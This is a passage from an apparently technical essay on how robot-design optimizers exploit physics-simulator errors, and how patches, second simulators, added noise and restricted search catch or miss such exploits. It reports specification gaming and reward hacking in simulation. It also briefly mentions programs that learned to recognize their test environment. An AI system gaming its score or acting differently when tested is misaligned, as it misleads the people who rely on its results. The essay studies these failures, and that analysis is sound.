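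The second simulator lies between these extremes. After each patch, finding the next exploit takes ten times as much search. The laboratory would probably have to make three or four patches before its runs stopped finding exploits. With ten times the computing power, it would then find about one more.

We can't tell from the anecdotes which row describes real physics engines, because none of them gives the number of candidates the optimizer tried between one exploit and the next. The hide-and-seek figures come closest. Box surfing appeared about 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, more than twice the roughly 110 million games that all the earlier stages took. But those earlier stages were mostly legitimate strategies, so the figures measure how long agents took to invent new strategies, not how rare engine faults were.

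If a million random candidates tested after a patch include no exploits, any remaining exploits probably make up less than about 3 in a million candidates (with 95% confidence). That is reassuring for another search of the same size, but not for one a hundred times larger. This estimate assumes that someone would recognize an exploit when they saw it.

The same arithmetic applies to testing ordinary software with random inputs, because only a fraction of possible inputs trigger each bug, and the easily triggered bugs tend to turn up first. But unlike a crash, which counts as a bug however little it affects anything else, an exploit matters only if it outscores the legitimate candidates. If legitimate walking is worth 10 points, a fault that lets an otherwise useless robot score 3 will never produce a winner. This may be why patching solved the problem in NERO but not in the carbon search,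 where the false scores were probably far better than any legitimate structure could achieve.

The model also assumes random draws, but optimizers can reach a tiny region much sooner by building on partial successes. Once a population has settled on one large exploit, it stops exploring elsewhere, so a second exploit that appears straight after a patch may have been easy to find all along and hidden only because the first one scored higher. For the team, the exploit has then moved, although the patch didn't create the second one.

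Real patches are rarely perfect. For example, a rule that forbids two atoms from occupying the same point may still allow them to be unrealistically close together. The patch then shrinks the exploitable region without removing it, and the optimizer's existing candidates are already very close to what remains. A patch can also introduce a new fault for the optimizer to exploit.

### Looking for exploits on purpose

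Engineers can use optimizers as testers because they are so good at finding faults. Robert Feldt did this after an evolutionary algorithm exploited a fault in his aircraft-braking simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that the experience led him to theories about using evolution to test software, which became important early work in search-based software engineering.

Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, built an automated bug-finder for physics engines. It uses fuzzing, a method that feeds a program many altered inputs and checks for wrong behaviour. The difficulty is knowing when a simulation is wrong without a real experiment for comparison. PHYFU relies on two checks:

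- In a predictable system without friction, two clearly different starting states should not end in the same final state. If they do, the engine has made an error.
- Many newer engines also compute gradients, which tell an optimizer how the result would change if the starting state changed slightly. PHYFU nudges a starting state and follows the gradients back. If they fail to bring the final state back to where it was, they are probably wrong.

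Generating sensible starting states was itself a problem. More than 70% of randomly posed robot arms were physically impossible, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. Google's Brax engine gave no warning when it simulated an arm that started below the floor. An optimizer free to choose a robot's starting pose could presumably have exploited this. Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a valid state, applying random forces and collecting the states that followed.

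PHYFU tested Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi and Stanford's Nimble in two scenarios each, with 10,000 inputs per scenario. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (about 7%) produced errors. The count per scenario ranged from 427 for bouncing balls in Warp to 1,183 for bouncing balls in Brax. More than 20 other inputs caused crashes. PHYFU also used feedback to prioritize starting states unlike those that had already passed. This usually found 30% to 40% more errors than the same search without feedback, and 195% more in one scenario. Some of the errors appeared only when several objects collided at once, which seldom happens with random inputs.

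These figures show that faults are common in respected engines, but they don't measure the number of exploits or even of distinct bugs. Thousands of inputs can trigger the same bug, and the developers had fixed two bugs by the time the paper appeared. PHYFU also did not test whether an error would raise a score. It excluded friction, and therefore most walking and gripping, where many robot exploits would occur.

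The two checks would also miss the energy error behind Sims's twitching swimmers. Euler's rule adds energy, but it still takes different starting states to different final states, and its gradients can be exactly right, so it would pass both. A tester looking for exploits could reward candidates for gaining more energy than their motors supply, as the swimmers did.

Reinforcement learning is well suited to that job. Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a blog post aimed at companies that make robots and self-driving cars, recommends training an agent to cause failures. In its example, a robot moves objects from a pile to a conveyor belt, and the agent chooses the objects and the belt's speed. The agent's reward is the negative of the robot's. This would expose weaknesses in the robot's controller, but a team could use the same method to test the physics engine by rewarding violations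 of physical laws. The post also mentions Modl.ai, a company whose bots test video games, and says that a couple of other companies have adopted the idea privately, but it doesn't report how many faults they found.

### A soccer league that keeps changing its rules

In RoboCup's 3D Simulation League, teams program simulated humanoid robots to play soccer, so each team has a reason to look for weaknesses in the shared simulator. Klaus Dorer told Robohub in *Tackling the 3D Simulation League* that the league's old simulator, SimSpark, dates from the early 2000s, and that its designers had to compromise on the physics to run 22 players at once.

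The organizers made up for some of those compromises with rules. RoboCup (2025) penalized any robot that "violates the normal physics rules" by passing one part of its body through another. The simulator froze the joints involved for one second, then could not freeze them again for another two. The rule tolerated overlaps of up to 4 centimetres to avoid false alarms. This kind of patch leaves the faulty physics in place but reduces the benefit of exploiting it. A team's optimizer could still gain from overlaps just under 4 centimetres, or from a movement whose benefit outweighed losing the joint for a third of the time. The rules don't record whether any team tried either.

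Another 2025 rule moved a player away when three or more robots touched at once, because frequent collisions made the simulator unstable. RoboCup (2017) announced a change unrelated to physics, intended to stop the automatic referee from missing some illegal double touches of the ball. The organizers also keep adjusting the limits on holding the ball while dribbling, which may be because of a simulator weakness or just because the games were dull.

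For 2026 the league replaced SimSpark with a simulator based on MuJoCo. The new rules omit the foul for self-collision. Better collision physics may have made it unnecessary, but the organizers give no reason, and they were still developing the automatic referee when they wrote the rules. They also cut teams from eleven players to seven and changed the robots, so comparing the two years would not isolate the engine's effect. Even with the new simulator, RoboCup (2026) forbids "unnatural behaviors that exploit weaknesses of the simulation" and threatens immediate disqualification for teams that use unfair methods.

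## Does testing a candidate in several simulators catch exploits?

Patching a simulator removes only the exploits that someone has noticed. Running the best candidates in a second simulator could expose unnoticed ones, because a candidate that depends on one simulator's error should score badly in a simulator without it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a resting can usually flew out of its basket in PhysX but rarely did in MuJoCo, so a robot that scored by launching cans in PhysX would probably have failed in MuJoCo. The check is weaker when the two simulators share an error, or when a team keeps testing candidates until one passes.

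### Held-out and in-the-loop simulators

An in-the-loop simulator produces the scores that the optimizer learns or selects from, while a held-out simulator only tests finished candidates. The same simulator can be used either way. RoboVerse's *Humanoid Locomotion*, a guide to training two-legged robots, lists IsaacGym, IsaacSim and MuJoCo for training, followed by tests in several simulators and then on a real robot. If a team trains only in IsaacGym, it can use MuJoCo as a held-out test. If it trains in both, MuJoCo is in the loop, and the optimizer can learn to exploit MuJoCo's errors too.

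Suppose an optimizer tries a million candidates in simulator A, and 1 in 100,000 exploits A and 1 in 100,000 exploits simulator B. About ten candidates will exploit A. If the two simulators' faults are independent, each candidate has 1 chance in 10 billion of exploiting both, so the expected number that exploit both is 0.0001. But if a tenth of A's exploits also work in B, the expected number is one, or 10,000 times as many.

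| Share of A's exploits that also work in B | Expected joint exploits in a million candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (independent faults) | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 5 | over 99% |

The value of a second simulator therefore depends mostly on how much its faults overlap with those of the first. Even a 1% overlap produces 1,000 times as many exploits that work in both simulators as independent faults would.

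### How a held-out test wears out

If the overlap is 10% and all ten or so exploits outscore every legitimate candidate in A, a team that tests only the winner in B has a 90% chance of catching the exploit. If it does, it knows that something is wrong with A, but it has no design to build.

The team would naturally test the runner-up next, then the third-placed candidate, and so on until one passes. A's exploits all rank above the legitimate candidates, so if any of them also works in B, the team will select an exploit. The chance of that is 63%, the same as if the optimizer had required a high score in both simulators from the start. After about ten tests, B has become part of the optimization loop and is no longer a held-out simulator.

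Smaller errors cause the same problem more gradually. In the earlier bell-curve model, with σT = 1 and σE = 0.5, the winner of a million-candidate search had a false part of 1.09 points. If a team compares finished designs in B and keeps the best, the false part of its B score is 0.34 points with ten designs and 0.72 with 1,000. So after 1,000 comparisons the held-out score already has two-thirds of the bias that a million-candidate search would give it. (This assumes that finished designs vary as much in true value as random candidates do. If they vary less, the false part is larger.)

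This can happen even if no program passes B's scores to the optimizer. An engineer who changes the reward, retrains the robot, checks the result in B and then changes the reward again is selecting on B by hand. A team can reduce this effect by fixing the number of tests in advance, or by saving a third simulator for one final test.

Some methods deliberately use the second simulator during optimization. Buckingham and Bongard (2017) evolved simple robots in a fast, crude simulator and let them gradually spread into a slower, more realistic one. They plan a chain of increasingly realistic simulators ending in the real world, with data sent back down the chain to improve the next transfer. This could produce better robots, but the realistic simulator then influences which candidates evolve and is no longer an independent check on them.

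### Why separate simulators share exploits

Two simulators can have overlapping faults even if their programmers never exchanged a line of code. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written simulator gives candidate x a large false score. The chance that two independently written simulators both do so, for a candidate picked at random, is the average of θ(x)², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

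The faults are independent across candidates only if the variance is zero, meaning that every candidate is equally hard to simulate. This is not true of robots, since a violent collision is much harder to simulate than a slow walk. Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 relies on violent collisions, each simulator has a 10% chance of overrating any such candidate, and neither overrates any others. Each simulator then overrates 1 candidate in 100,000, as before, but a tenth of the first simulator's exploits also work in the second. A million candidates would contain one joint exploit on average, even if the simulators shared no code.

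Physics engines also have a good deal in common by design:

- **Rigid bodies.** A gait that would bend a real leg out of line can pass in every engine that treats the leg as rigid.
- **Friction laws.** Engines approximate Coulomb's law in different ways, but usually with a fixed friction coefficient. None of them will then penalize a robot for wearing its rubber feet smooth.
- **Robot description files.** These list the masses, joint limits and motor strengths of a particular robot. If a file makes a motor 20% too strong, the robot is too strong in every engine that loads it.
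- **Omissions.** A gait that would drain a real battery has the same unfair advantage in every simulator that leaves the battery out.

People who compare engines often increase the overlap between them. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots in several engines at once and gave each engine the same friction settings, motor models, gravity, time step and robot description, as far as the software allowed. Matching the settings keeps a robot from failing in the second engine merely because someone entered a different mass, but it also copies any mistake in those settings to every engine.

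Adding more simulators doesn't help with an error they all share. Suppose nine of ten exploits depend on bugs found only in simulator A, and the tenth depends on the lack of a battery model. A second simulator may catch the first nine, but the tenth will still pass in every simulator that lacks a battery model.

There are also fewer distinct engines than product names. *TRANSIC* (2024), a study of robots that assemble furniture, used Isaac Gym with Nvidia's PhysX physics engine, which Isaac Sim also uses. A lecture at Stanford (2026) grouped MuJoCo, MuJoCo XLA, MuJoCo Warp and mjlab as one family, so a robot that passes in all four has passed four related tests.

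Related simulators can disagree a great deal. Truong and colleagues saw one robot's success rate fall by more than half between two platforms that both use Bullet. A failure in the second simulator therefore doesn't prove that the two have independent faults, because a difference in set-up unrelated to the physics could have caused it.

### Designs that fail in an equally simple simulator

A candidate that fails in a second simulator may also be fragile without being an exploit, or the second simulator may be wrong. Antoine Ligot and Mauro Birattari studied this problem with robot swarms at the Université libre de Bruxelles. They used e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that sense obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and nearby robots. An optimizer designed the robots' control software in a simulator called ARGoS.

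Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, designed software in one simulation model and then tested it in another, which they called a pseudo-reality. Scores dropped, as they usually do on real robots. Some designs also changed rank, beating another design in the first model but losing to it in the second. Unlike a general drop, a rank inversion means the optimizer kept the wrong candidate.

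The second model was no more complex than the first, so a difference in complexity can't explain these results. Roboticists often explain the reality gap that way, by saying that the real world is more complex than the simulator. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, which later used the same kind of test, describes the difference between the models as a change in noise settings. For example, the wheels might slip by a different random amount, or a robot might miss a different share of its neighbours' messages.

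A follow-up, Ligot and Birattari's *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, tested swarms on two tasks. In foraging, robots earned points by entering a source area and then a nest. In aggregation, they had to gather on one of two black areas. Ligot and Birattari had picked the second model by trial and error to reproduce earlier results from real robots, which made some drop in score almost inevitable. They therefore repeated the tests with second models drawn at random from a range around the first, and scores still dropped.

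They conclude that the reality gap is an overfitting problem. The optimizer adapts its designs to details of one model, so they perform worse when those details change, even if the new model is no closer to reality. Evidence from real robots gives this view some support. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* compared several design methods that used the same simulator and robots, and some lost far more of their score than others on the real robots. A random walk, which no optimizer had tuned, behaved similarly in simulation and reality, suggesting that the simulator was reasonably accurate for ordinary motion.

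Overfitting still depends on simulator error, though, because an optimizer can only overfit to a difference between the model and reality, and a perfect model of the task would have none. The random walk also tests the simulator only in the states the walk reaches. The experiments show that the score can drop a lot even when the simulator isn't crude, but they don't show how much it would drop with a much better one.

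### A good test that was no better for design

Ligot and Birattari (2022) later tested held-out simulators on a much larger scale in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*. They collected 1,021 pieces of control software from seven earlier studies, covering 45 tasks. People had written some of the software by hand, and optimizers had produced the rest in the same ARGoS model, which the paper calls M_A. All of it had already run on real e-pucks. They compared three ways of predicting the real score: running the software again in M_A, in the hand-picked second model M_B, or in one model drawn at random from the range around M_A.

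They measured the error of each prediction as ((predicted score − real score)/real score)². An error of 1 means the prediction was off by the entire real score, and an error of 0.26 means it was off by about half of it.

| Simulator used for the prediction | Median error | Pairs in which it picked the better design |
|---|---|---|
| M_A, used for design | 1.00 | 47% |
| M_B, held out | 0.26 | 54% |
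| One random model, held out | 0.41 | 51% |

The held-out models predicted the scores much better, but they were barely better than chance at choosing between two designs. M_B did well only when the two designs came from different kinds of method, such as an evolved neural network and a human-written program. It picked the better design in 67% of those pairs, compared with 51% for M_A. When both designs came from the same kind of method, M_B was right 46% of the time and M_A 45%.

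An optimizer's finalists nearly always come from the same method, so these results suggest that a team can use a second simulator to detect that its method produces unreliable designs, but not to choose among ten similar designs. The evidence of unreliability was strongest for evolved neural networks, where the median error was almost 26 in M_A and 1 in M_B. For designs assembled from ready-made behaviours, M_A was already fairly accurate, and the held-out models added almost nothing.

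Taking the median of 50 random models reduced the error from 0.41 to about 0.30, which was still worse than M_B alone. Beyond about ten models, the changes in error were not statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect if the models share most of their faults, and these models differed only in their noise.

Ligot and Birattari then asked whether M_B, which predicted reality much better than M_A, would also be a better model for designing robots. They ran two design methods on two tasks in each model, ten times each, and tested the resulting 80 designs on a swarm of 20 real robots. The methods were EvoStick, which evolves neural networks, and Chocolate, which combines ready-made behaviours.

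| Design method | Average loss of score on real robots when designed in M_A | When designed in M_B |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |

The differences between the two models are well within the margins of error. M_B was a better predictor only while it was held out. Once the optimizer could select on its scores, designs from M_B lost as much score on real robots as designs from M_A. This is some of the clearest evidence that a simulator can lose its value as a test when it is used for optimization. It also looks a lot like the exploits moved, although the experiment measured lost score and did not identify individual exploits.

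The choice of method made a much bigger difference than the choice of simulator. Chocolate can only combine behaviours that somebody has already built, so it has fewer ways to adapt to a simulator's quirks. (The restrictions that engineers place on thin members in topology optimization help for a similar reason.)

The two models in this experiment differed only in their noise, so it provides little evidence about engines with different contact physics. Ligot and Birattari had originally tuned M_B to imitate the failures of designs from M_A on these same two tasks, which could explain why M_B predicted those failures better without being more realistic in general.

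They suggest that future design methods could use a second simulator to decide when to stop optimizing, or to discard candidates that seem unlikely to work on real robots. Either use could save many robot trials, but it would make the second simulator part of the optimization, so the team would need another test to find out how much of the improvement was real.

### Training in three engines at once

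If a second simulator will influence the search anyway, a team can run the optimizer on several simulators from the start and hope that no exploit works in all of them. Boeing and Braunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, proposed evolving controllers in several physics simulators at once. The simulators' differences covered a range of plausible physics, and a controller that worked across that range could be transferred directly to a physical robot.

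PolySim applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to copy 14 recorded human motions. An attempt failed if the average error in the position of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a metre. They trained the controllers in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, separately and in combination, and held out MuJoCo for testing. The table gives success rates from their results. The MuJoCo figure for controllers trained in all three engines is calculated from the gains they report.

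| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

Training in all three engines raised success in MuJoCo to 56.4%, from 3.6% with IsaacSim alone. The paper's headline result gives this improvement as 52.8%, but the unit is percentage points.

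The gain from training in several engines depends heavily on which single engine is used for comparison. It was 52.8 points over IsaacSim and 44.3 over Genesis, but only 6.4 over IsaacGym. One motion out of 14 equals 7.1 points, so the improvement over the best single engine is less than one extra motion. Training in several engines mainly protected against choosing a bad one, which is still useful because a team can't know in advance which engine will transfer best.

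Adding an engine did not always help. In tests on unfamiliar simulators, controllers trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than those trained in Genesis alone, but much better in IsaacGym than those trained in either engine alone. When Lei and colleagues trained controllers in one engine after another instead of in parallel, the controllers tended to forget what they had learned in the earlier engines.

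A further test fits the idea that related engines share faults. Controllers trained in IsaacGym or IsaacSim alone, with randomized physical parameters, succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. Training in both engines together also gave 10%, though it reduced the average position error. Adding Genesis, which unlike the other two doesn't use PhysX, raised success to 100%. But the test covered only one motion and didn't include training in Genesis alone, which might have done just as well.

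The table also shows that a failed cross-check can be misleading. Controllers trained in IsaacGym succeeded every time in that engine but only 32% of the time in IsaacSim, so a team that treated every failure as an exploit would have rejected about two-thirds of them. But these controllers were copying human motions, which left little room for physically impossible ones, and many of the failures probably came from ordinary fragility.

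Passing in MuJoCo also doesn't guarantee success in the real world. Lei and colleagues trained controllers in several engines, ran them on a real G1 robot, and report that every deployment succeeded. They don't give the number of attempts or any results for a controller trained in only one engine, so the robot trials don't show whether the additional engines helped.

Training in all three engines added little computing time if the team was already using a slow one. A round took 4.7 seconds with Genesis alone and 5.0 seconds with all three running in parallel. IsaacGym took at most 2.1 seconds a round, so training in all three took more than twice as long, with a gain of 6.4 points.

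### What PolySim's theorem assumes

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that training in several engines gives a smaller gap than training in any one of them. They describe each engine by its transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The mixture they analyse is

T_mix = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + w₃T₃,

where the weights w add up to 1. At every time step, in effect, the program picks one of the engines at random and lets it compute the next state. The error of a rule in a given situation is the average distance by which its predicted states miss the real ones. The gap in a controller's total score is then at most a constant times the rule's largest error in any situation. The proof assumes that some mixture has a smaller largest error than any single engine.

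The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which can easily fail. Suppose one engine predicts that a foot will land 10 centimetres ahead, another predicts 12, and the real foot lands at 11. A mixture that picks each engine half the time predicts either 10 or 12, never 11, so it is always wrong by 1 centimetre, just like each engine alone. When the real outcome is certain, as it nearly is in ordinary mechanics, a mixture's error in any one situation is the weighted average of the engines' errors, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them.

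A mixture can still reduce the worst error if the engines are wrong in different situations. Suppose one engine is off by 2 centimetres in landings and exact in sliding, and another is the reverse. An equal mixture is off by 1 centimetre on average in both, half the worst error of either engine alone. The benefit of a held-out test also depends on the engines having different faults, so both methods may fail if all three engines leave out the same thing.

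The proof also doesn't fully support the theorem. It shows a smaller upper limit on the gap, which doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The theorem is meant to hold for any set of controllers, but suppose the set contains only a controller that stands still, which the first engine simulates perfectly and the second makes fall over. The first engine then has no gap and the mixture has one, even if the mixture has the smaller worst-case error overall. The proof also uses the best possible weights, which nobody can calculate without knowing the real physics.

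PolySim runs each episode entirely in one engine, so it doesn't run this mixture either. If one engine makes a robot drift 1 centimetre to the left at every step and another makes it drift 1 centimetre to the right, a robot in the mixture will typically be about 10 centimetres off course after 100 steps, because most of the drift cancels out. In separate episodes, it always ends up 100 centimetres off, on one side or the other. Learning to cope with both drifts may well produce a sturdier controller, but the theorem doesn't cover that training.

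Separate episodes could also let a controller detect which engine it is in. After a few steps of drifting left, a controller with some memory could switch to movements that exploit that engine, as Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to recognize his test environment. This is harder with the mixture, because the engine changes unpredictably from step to step.

Catching exploits also depends on how the optimizer combines the scores. Training on a mix of episodes rewards the average, so a bug worth 10 points in one of three equally weighted engines still adds 3.3 points. Using the lowest of the three scores would remove that reward unless the exploit worked in all three, but it would also reject any good design that a single engine underrated. If each engine independently failed 20% of good designs by mistake, requiring a pass in all three would reject about half of the good designs.

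## Is it better to add noise or avoid doubtful regions than to add accuracy?

Engineers can also keep an optimizer from exploiting a simulator's errors without correcting them. They can vary the doubtful parts of the simulator at random, so that no design can depend on them, or confine the search to behaviours that the simulator predicts well. Both methods can work even with a crude simulator, but they also discard some designs that would have worked on the real machine.

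### Making a simulator unreliable where it is wrong

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, started from the observation that a simulator has to be accurate only about the features a controller actually uses. A robot that senses its surroundings only by sonar cannot depend on the colour of the walls, so nobody needs to model colour. The designer can therefore choose a few features that are enough for the task and force evolution to ignore the rest. Jakobi calls the result a minimal simulation. Building one takes three steps:

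1. Choose the features of the world that the behaviour needs, and model them. Everything else in the program is filler, which exists only because a simulator has to return some value in every situation.
2. Change the filler at random from one trial to the next, so that a controller that relies on it does well in some trials and badly in others.
3. Change the modelled features slightly from trial to trial as well, by roughly as much as they are likely to be wrong.

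A controller's score is its average over several trials. Suppose one controller earns 100 points in the fifth of trials where the filler suits it and 20 points in the rest. Its average is 36, so it loses to a legitimate controller that earns 60 every time. If the lucky trials were worth 300 points, its average would be 76 and it would win. The method therefore works best when a controller can't score very high in a single trial. In one of Jakobi's experiments, the maximum score for a trial was 100.

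The variation also has to come between trials, because an optimizer can exploit constant noise like any other feature. Two years earlier, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. They used a simulator with no noise, with the noise measured on the real robot, or with twice as much. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, then scored out of ten how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

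| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and the samples are small, but some of the failures are informative. In the simulator without noise, one controller circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it hit things.

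With double noise, one light-seeking controller developed a new exploit that depended on the noise. When the simulated robot faced the lamp, the readings from its two light sensors were each slightly too low to trigger a response, and it moved forward only when random fluctuations pushed both readings up together. The real sensors fluctuated less, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp. Jakobi later explained that the exploit arose because the extra noise was present in every trial. If the noise level had varied, the exploit would have failed in the quieter trials.

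### Two robots trained in crude simulators

In Jakobi's first test of the full method, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second corridor.

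This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi treated that stretch of wall as filler, so he made the sensors facing it return high values in some trials, low values in others and random values in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 centimetres and made the robot veer by a different amount in each trial.

Evolution took about four hours and simulated roughly 17 months of driving. The resulting controller succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of those were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any it had trained in.

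In his second test, a larger robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had evolved controllers for this task on the real machine in 1994. Those controllers succeeded about 80% of the time in steady light but failed completely under a set of lamps that flashed at different rates.

Jakobi's simulation gave each type of surface a range of brightness values instead of modeling the lamps. On the camera's scale of 0 to 15, a pixel aimed at a black wall returned 0 to 13, one aimed at either shape returned 14 to 15, and one aimed at the floor or ceiling could return any value. How the values varied within these ranges changed from trial to trial. Under the flashing lamps, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials, and one of the five failures happened while Jakobi was standing in the light.

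These results are impressive, especially as the 1994 controllers had evolved on the real robot and so faced no reality gap. But a different type of neural network may explain part of the improvement. Jakobi switched types after repeated runs with the 1994 type failed to produce a reliable controller in his simulator. He also didn't compare his simulator with a more accurate one, or with the same simulator without the random variation. The experiments therefore show that a crude simulator can be good enough, but not that it is better than an accurate one.

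### What domain randomization can't reach

Roboticists now use a similar method called domain randomization, which varies a simulator's parameters during training. In an early post, Peng, Pinto and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a robot to push a hockey puck around a table while randomizing 95 properties, including the mass of each part of the robot, the puck's friction, the height of the table, the delay between actions and the noise in the robot's observations. A network with no memory failed at the task, but one with memory could use the puck's recent motion to infer how that particular table behaved and adjust.

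Randomizing made training about three times slower. Peng and colleagues nevertheless expected randomization to contribute more to general-purpose robots than making simulators match reality.

Adding noise can help, as it did when Jin and colleagues varied the simulated scenes during reinforcement learning. But changing the numbers in a simulator's equations does not change the form of those equations. If a simulator has no battery model, a robot training in it never runs low on power, even with a thousand different friction coefficients.

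Sims's twitching swimmers used an exploit that randomization would not remove. Without friction, Euler's rule multiplies the energy of an oscillating limb by 1 + (ωh)² at every time step, where ω is the limb's angular frequency and h is the length of the step. Randomizing masses and muscle strengths changes ω, and randomizing the time step changes h. The factor is above 1 for every combination, so a twitching swimmer would gain free energy in every trial.

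Jakobi's method requires the random versions of a feature to have nothing in common, but here they all add energy. An engineer could meet this requirement by removing energy in half of the trials, though they would first have to know about the error. Training across several engines, as Lei and colleagues did, varies the equations as well as the numbers, so it can guard against some errors that nobody has identified.

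Too much variation can also make a robot needlessly cautious. Suppose a running robot earns a score equal to its speed, or zero if it runs too fast for the floor's grip and falls. The real floor allows a speed of L, and the simulator picks the limit uniformly at random between L(1 − w) and L(1 + w). As long as w is no more than a third, the robot gets its best average score by running at L(1 − w), which is slow enough for the most slippery floor. The real robot then runs 10% slower than it could when w is 10%, and a third slower when w is a third.

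With a wider range, the speed lost by slowing down further outweighs the benefit of fewer falls. When w is 50%, the best choice is 0.75L, and the robot falls in a quarter of simulated trials. A team that wants a reliable robot would have to penalize falls more heavily, which would slow the robot down again. A controller with memory can avoid part of this slowdown by starting slowly, sensing how much the robot's feet slip and then speeding up.

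### Monsters that never fire

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested the effect of randomness in a learned simulator and found both a clear exploit and some overcaution. They used a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the level counts as solved when the average score is above 750.

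They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. These predictions formed a playable imitation of the game, in which an evolutionary algorithm trained a controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers.

In early runs, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such controllers usually reach states far from the recorded data, where the predictions are wrong. The controller could also read the prediction network's internal memory, which they compare to seeing all the internal states of the game engine.

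The prediction network gives probabilities for several possible futures, such as a monster firing or holding still, and the program draws one of them. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the network gives a monster a 1% chance of firing, that chance stays at 1% when τ is 1, falls to about 0.01% at τ = 0.5, and practically disappears at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1.3 it rises to almost 3%.

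Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 games of real Doom. The ± figures show how much scores varied.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
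| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly always survived to the end in the simulator but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn from.

Most of the improvement came as τ rose from 0.50 to 1.00, but that is weak evidence for adding noise. At 1.00 the program uses the network's own probabilities, while lower settings suppress events that the network correctly learned were possible. Raising τ to 1.00 therefore made the simulator more faithful to its training data.

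The step from 1.00 to 1.15 is the better test, because it adds randomness beyond the network's own estimate. The simulated score fell by 227 points and the real score rose by 224. With 100 games at each setting, a difference of that size is unlikely to come from chance variation between games, but it could come from chance variation in training if each row describes a single trained controller.

At a temperature of 1.30, average survival time in the real game fell by 31% and varied only a quarter as much from game to game. Ha and Schmidhuber describe this as a less risky strategy. A player who mainly wants to avoid very early deaths might prefer it despite the lower average.

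Anyone who chose the temperature by simulated score would have picked 0.10, which gave the lowest real score in the table. Tuning the noise therefore requires trials in the real system, though far fewer than training there would.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, again concludes that a higher temperature helps prevent exploits. Researchers have also tried penalizing candidates for entering states where a learned simulator is uncertain, which keeps the search near familiar states instead of making the whole simulator noisier.

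### Searching only where the simulator is trusted

Jakobi later built a simulator that needed no added noise. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), he used it to evolve controllers for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. Modeling what happens when two legs clash or the belly drags along the ground would have taken a great deal of measurement. A robot that is walking well avoids both, so he made the simulator accurate only for good walking.

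For everything else he used simple rules. The program subtracted points for being unstable or dragging the belly. It also let every leg contribute to the robot's speed, with lower legs given more weight. This rule is wrong, because a real leg can't push the robot while it is in the air. But a simulated robot still goes fastest when it lifts the legs moving the wrong way and plants the ones that are pushing, as a real robot should. The physics was badly wrong for most movements, but the errors didn't lead to high scores for bad walking.

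Jakobi reports that the controllers worked on the real robot, but gives no measurements because its legs had no position sensors. He also concedes that the method may be useless when nobody knows in advance what successful movement looks like. This is a serious limitation because people often use an optimizer to find that out.

The transferability approach instead uses real trials to learn where the simulator can be trusted. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) developed it for walking robots. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe the aim as making the optimizer aware of the simulation's limits. In outline:

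1. The optimizer evolves controllers in the simulator as usual.
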